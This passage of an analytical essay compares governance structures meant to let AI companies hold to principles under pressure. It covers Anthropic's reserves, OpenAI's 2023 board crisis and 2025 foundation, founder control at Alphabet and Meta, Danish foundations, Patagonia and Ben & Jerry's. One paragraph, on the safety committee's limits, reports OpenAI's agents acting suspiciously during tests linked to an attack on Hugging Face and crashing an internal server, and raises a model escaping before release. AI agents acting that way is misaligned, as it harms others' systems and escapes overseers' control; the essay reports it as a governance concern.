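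Anthropic could survive such a loss for some time. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together these would cover more than three years of payments at the current rate, even with no revenue. That is a larger reserve than most companies in a dispute with a government have had.

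The protection that Anthropic's structure gives its directors is less useful during a long pause in development. Shareholders can't vote them out for accepting the resulting loss, but the company's public purpose doesn't entitle them to delay payments to suppliers. Anthropic ordered its computing capacity well in advance, expecting to keep growing. During a pause, it could use some of that capacity to serve existing customers, but it would still owe an average of about $5.9 billion a month, and customers might leave for a rival with newer models.

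## How other ownership structures have held up under pressure

Anthropic went public with its present structure only in November 2026, so the best evidence on how such structures hold up under pressure comes from other companies. At those companies, legal control protected a principle only when the people who had that control wanted to use it and could keep the business running afterwards. OpenAI's directors used their control in November 2023 and lost most of it within five days.

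### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote and could not overrule the decision. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

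The staff had the most leverage. According to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless every director resigned. An employee who resigns alone gives up a salary and changes little, but these employees could have left together and kept working for Altman, because Microsoft had hired him and, the letter said, had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

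They also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, but had not yet sent the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. Loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that had barely explained itself probably mattered too, and nobody can tell how many people would have signed without the share sale.

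Investors could not vote, but they could refuse to invest more money. Some considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, which would have made it harder for the company to raise funds and seemed intended to make the directors resign. Investors and employees also worked together to some extent, since Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' letter.

The board's main difficulty was that if the staff left, Microsoft could continue much of the same research under Altman, whom the directors had just dismissed, and without a nonprofit in control. The directors would have kept their authority over OpenAI, but few people would have still worked there. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had helped organise the dismissal, but he came to fear that OpenAI would collapse and voted to bring Altman back, Republic World reports.

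The dispute involved more than safety and profit. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI and blamed a loss of trust between Altman and the board. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion but without a full inquiry or advance notice to key stakeholders, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Helen Toner, one of the four directors, later said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety was at least relevant.

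A better-prepared board might have held out by giving its reasons, choosing a successor the staff respected and speaking to Microsoft beforehand. The directors still won some concessions. Altman and Greg Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats, Altman accepted an investigation, and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, remained a director.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

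OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the idea under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. In October 2025 it adopted a structure in which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's stake at 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent. Employees and other investors owned the rest.

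New share sales have since reduced the foundation's stake to about 22.5 percent, but its control does not depend on the size of the stake. A special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time.

The foundation has a financial interest in growth, unlike the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board. It will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17 percent a year (10^(1/15) = 1.166). The money would go to charity and not to the directors, but people who run a charity can still be reluctant to give up billions of dollars for it.

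The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI is stricter on safety than Delaware's ordinary rules for public benefit corporations. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract also gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety.

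A public official can enforce these promises, unlike Anthropic's purpose, which only shareholders can enforce. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California can take a dispute over its agreement with OpenAI to a San Francisco court.

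The protection has gaps. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a new mission, but the agreement gives the state no explicit veto over either. It also does not stop the foundation's board from giving up its special shares. Both attorneys general are elected politicians, so a future one might enforce the agreement weakly or use it to pursue a quarrel with the company.

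When OpenAI announced the new structure, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, gave some evidence against this in 2026, when he testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no resistance. He said its requests for more information had delayed other models. He did not say which models were delayed or for how long, so the delays may have cost OpenAI very little.

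Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes that testimony but doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff. The attack on Hugging Face in July raised the same doubt. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity by its agents to a test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee. The power to halt releases does little to stop a model from escaping before release, although the committee's remit also covers development.

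### The same people on both boards

In October 2025 every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". But it means the people who are supposed to supervise the company as its owner are mostly supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

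The agreement with California required that, within a year, the foundation's board have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI.

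*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the structure's first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors, including Altman, still sit on both boards. It also objects to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares.

Two of the 11 directors can't win a vote on their own. Christiano's seat on the safety committee may matter more, because the committee has its own powers and he knows the technology well enough to question what the company tells him. Asking OpenAI to delay a model by a few weeks is also much less likely to start a staff revolt than dismissing the chief executive. If the committee ever tried to stop OpenAI's work for a year, employees and investors would have the same leverage as in 2023, with far more money at stake.

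### Founder control at Alphabet and Meta

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta, which owns Facebook, rely on their founders instead of a nonprofit. Both have dual-class shares, and the founders' class carries ten votes a share. If founders own a fraction f of all the shares, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each, the founders' part of the vote is:

10f / (10f + 1 − f)

Founders whose shares carry ten votes each, when other shares carry one, have half the votes if they own about 9 percent of the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 percent of Meta, which gives him about 60 percent of the vote. Alphabet has also issued shares with no votes, so it can raise money without reducing the voting power of its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half the votes.

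Investors increasingly accept such terms. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reports. Since 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

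This does not show that founder control raises returns. Better companies may have dual-class shares more often because their founders have the bargaining power to demand extra votes, while founders of weaker companies have to accept ordinary shares.

Longer studies are less favourable to dual-class companies. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that investors at first value these companies more highly than similar single-class ones, but that the premium disappears six to nine years after they go public. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American dual-class companies were worth more when insiders were entitled to more of the profits, and less when insiders held more of the votes. A founder with many votes but little stock loses little money from a bad decision. Anthropic's founders could eventually be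 in that position, because they can keep their controlling vote after giving away nearly all their shares.

These studies measure returns and market value, so they cannot show whether founders keep their principles. Google's record on that is mixed. In January 2010, after hackers broke into its systems and targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google announced that it would stop censoring its search results in China. Two months later it moved the service to Hong Kong. Brin, who was born in the Soviet Union, was a leading advocate of the decision. Google gave up a growing market to defy a government, although China supplied only a small part of its revenue. No shareholder could have stopped it.

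Page and Brin still controlled the votes in 2018, when Google was developing a censored search engine for China. The company abandoned the project after the press revealed it and employees protested. The founders also held their majority in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Their control did not protect the pledge, whether they agreed with the change or simply did not intervene.

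Zuckerberg's control of Meta has protected him from shareholders. In 2019 about 68 percent of the votes cast by the company's outside investors supported replacing him as chairman with an independent director, but the proposal failed. Meta's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and the share price fell by almost two thirds, but nobody could remove him. The falling price still affected his decisions, since he cut 11,000 jobs that November, though he kept investing in virtual reality.

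Zuckerberg's control of Meta did less to protect it from political pressure. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump took office, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme. Zuckerberg said that the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that he wanted to restore free expression. Trump had previously threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump answered, "Probably." Zuckerberg may have been sincere, but because he controlled the company, Trump had only one person to persuade or frighten.

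### Companies owned by foundations

In Denmark, foundations control many large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. These industrial foundations have no owners, and their boards must follow the founder's charter, which usually requires them to run the business well and give money to causes such as science. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares but has about 77 percent of the votes, so outside investors provide most of the capital without gaining control.

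Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied foundation-owned companies for three decades. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found that these companies change owners less often than other Danish companies, borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer. According to an often-cited figure from the Danish research, about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies last 40 years, compared with 10 percent of others. That is equivalent to losing 1.3 percent of the foundation-owned companies each year and 5.6 percent of the rest.

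Some of this difference probably comes from selection. Founders rarely give a foundation a company that is about to fail, and many wait until late in life, when the business has survived its riskiest years. Suppose 8 percent of the remaining ordinary companies disappear in each of the first 20 years, leaving 19 percent. For 10 percent to reach year 40, about 53 percent of those survivors must last another 20 years. At that later rate, 28 percent of established companies would last another 40 years (0.53 × 0.53). In this hypothetical example, comparing only established companies would reduce the gap from 50 percentage points to 32.

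Foundation-owned companies do not seem to sacrifice profit for long survival. Thomsen and Rose (2004), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange did no worse than other companies in accounting profits, share returns or market value. This is surprising, because a foundation has no owners who get richer when the company does well. But companies that their foundations managed badly may have failed or left the exchange before the study, which would make foundation ownership look more profitable than it is.

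Hansmann and Thomsen (2021), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, offer an explanation that bears directly on OpenAI. They measured the "managerial distance" between each foundation's board and the company it owned, and found that companies performed better when the two were more separate. A foundation director who does not help run the company can judge its managers as an outside owner would. Performance here means profit, and the relationship might also run the other way, since a foundation has less reason to get involved when its company is doing well. Still, nine of OpenAI's 11 directors serve on both boards, which is close to the opposite of what these findings would support.

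Novo Nordisk shows that a controlling foundation can act forcefully. The company's chief executive left in 2025 after it lost ground in weight-loss drugs and its shares fell by more than half. That October the foundation demanded more new directors than the board would accept. The chairman and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chairman took over. Other shareholders had too few votes to help the directors. But the foundation was trying to restore the company's commercial success, so this is little evidence of whether it would give up profit for a principle.

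Foundation ownership gives no special protection against a government. Carlsberg, which a foundation controls, decided to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In July 2023, soon after Carlsberg agreed to sell its Russian brewer, Baltika, the Russian state took control of the business. On the same day, the state seized the Russian unit of Danone, a French food company with ordinary shareholders.

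### Patagonia's purpose trust

Patagonia, an American outdoor clothing company, has separated control from profit more completely than any of these companies. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2 percent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. The other 98 percent, all nonvoting, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its dividends on protecting nature. At the time, the company was reportedly worth about $3 billion and made around $100 million a year in profit.

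Patagonia has no outside investors, so nobody can buy it against the trust's wishes or complain that its environmental commitments reduce their dividends. Chouinard had considered selling the company or listing it on the stock market, but did not trust new owners to keep its values.

The structure has not yet faced a serious public test. Patagonia's best-known fight with a government came in 2017, when it sued the first Trump administration for shrinking the Bears Ears national monument in Utah. The family still owned the company then, so the lawsuit is evidence of the family's convictions rather than the trust's strength. Because family members help guide the trust, a better test will come when people who never worked with Chouinard have to choose between an environmental commitment and the survival of the business.

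### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would have primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Unilever would control finance and operations and appoint the chief executive. The independent directors could choose most of their successors, but they did not own the company.

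In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. This resembles a usage restriction, because the company refused to supply a product where it believed doing so caused harm. Israel's government objected, and several American states with laws against boycotts of Israel moved to sell their investments in Unilever, Ben & Jerry's parent company. New York State's pension fund withdrew about $111 million, a tiny part of Unilever's market value, but the dispute also brought lawsuits and bad publicity.

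Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the Israeli business to the local company that already made and distributed the ice cream there, and that company continued to sell it in the territories. The independent board sued, arguing that the sale violated its authority over the brand's social mission. Unilever said it had the right to make operational decisions. A federal judge refused to block the sale because the board had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December.

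The settlement did not last. In November 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of stopping it from speaking publicly about Gaza. It later alleged that Unilever was removing its chief executive, David Stever, over the brand's activism. Unilever denied wrongdoing. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025, saying the company had lost its independence. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, and new term limits soon forced out the independent board's chair. Magnum said the changes would improve governance.

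A contract gave the independent board the right to object, but Unilever owned the assets and could sell them. The board could not prevent the sales it objected to, though the public learned of each dispute and Unilever spent years in court.

### Comparing the structures

| Structure | Who decides | Pressure it resists | Pressure it does not resist | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Directors with no duty to investors | Shareholder votes | Staff leaving together, investors withholding money | Dismissed the chief executive and reversed within five days |
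| OpenAI Foundation, since 2025 | Foundation directors, mostly also on the company's board | Shareholder votes, takeovers | Staff and investor exits, directors' conflicts of interest | Two formal requests to delay models |
| Founder shares at Alphabet and Meta | One or two founders | Shareholder votes, takeovers | A founder's change of mind, threats against the founder | Left China in 2010; dropped the weapons pledge in 2025 |
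| Danish industrial foundation | A foundation board bound by a charter | Takeovers, short-term investors | Government seizure, commercial decline | Replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025 |
| Patagonia's purpose trust | Trustees guided partly by the family | Investors of every kind | A government, trustees who lose interest | None in public since 2022 |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | The parent company, if the two disagree | Quiet changes to the brand's mission | The parent's power to sell assets | Lawsuits, but failed to stop the sale |
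| Anthropic's trust and founder share | Directors, most of them chosen by trustees | Shareholder votes, takeovers | A government ban, agreement between founders and employees | None in public since the listing |

These structures can all stop outside shareholders from taking control, except at Ben & Jerry's, where the only shareholder disagreed with the company. None of them can stop employees from resigning or a government from imposing sanctions. OpenAI's agreement with California is unusual in giving an official outside the company a formal role, though Denmark also has a public authority that supervises its industrial foundations.

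Most of the evidence concerns financial pressure. Only the cases of Google in China, Carlsberg in Russia and, less directly, Ben & Jerry's involved a government that could punish a company for its position. Google and Carlsberg left those markets, which a company can afford to do if it earns most of its revenue elsewhere. An American AI company can't leave the United States so easily. OpenAI's structure did not lead it to refuse a Pentagon contract in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether its safety committee reviewed the contract.

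### Which structure could pay for a leading AI lab?

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding purpose. At the trial in May 2026, Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money the company needed (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman was right.

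The sums support Altman's view that OpenAI needed investors. OpenAI received about $130 million in donations while it was a pure nonprofit. In spring 2026 it raised $122 billion in a single round at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Patagonia would need more than 1,200 years to earn $122 billion at its reported 2022 profits.

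A mission-focused owner does not always have to give up control to raise money. OpenAI had wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight, but investors provided the $122 billion with that oversight still in place. In return, the restructuring had removed an earlier cap on their profits. Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares to the public although buyers could expect almost no influence over its board. Investors seem willing to do without votes as long as they can expect large returns.

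Even Patagonia could in principle raise outside money under its current structure, because its voting shares are already separate from the shares that earn the profits. The trust could keep every vote while the company sold nonvoting shares to investors. But those investors would expect a return, and the company would face the pressure Chouinard wanted to avoid.

Alphabet and Meta, which spent about $91 billion and $72 billion respectively on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, can pay for AI from their existing businesses. They therefore depend less on new investors, and a founder could stop training a model without breaking a promise to them. These companies can best afford a long pause, but only their founders could insist on it.

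OpenAI has less freedom. Amazon promised $50 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised, but Bloomberg Law reports that $35 billion of this depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If the safety committee ordered a delay that postponed both, OpenAI could have to wait for more than a quarter of the total. Amazon has no say in who sits on the foundation's board, but the directors would have to consider how to run the company without that money.
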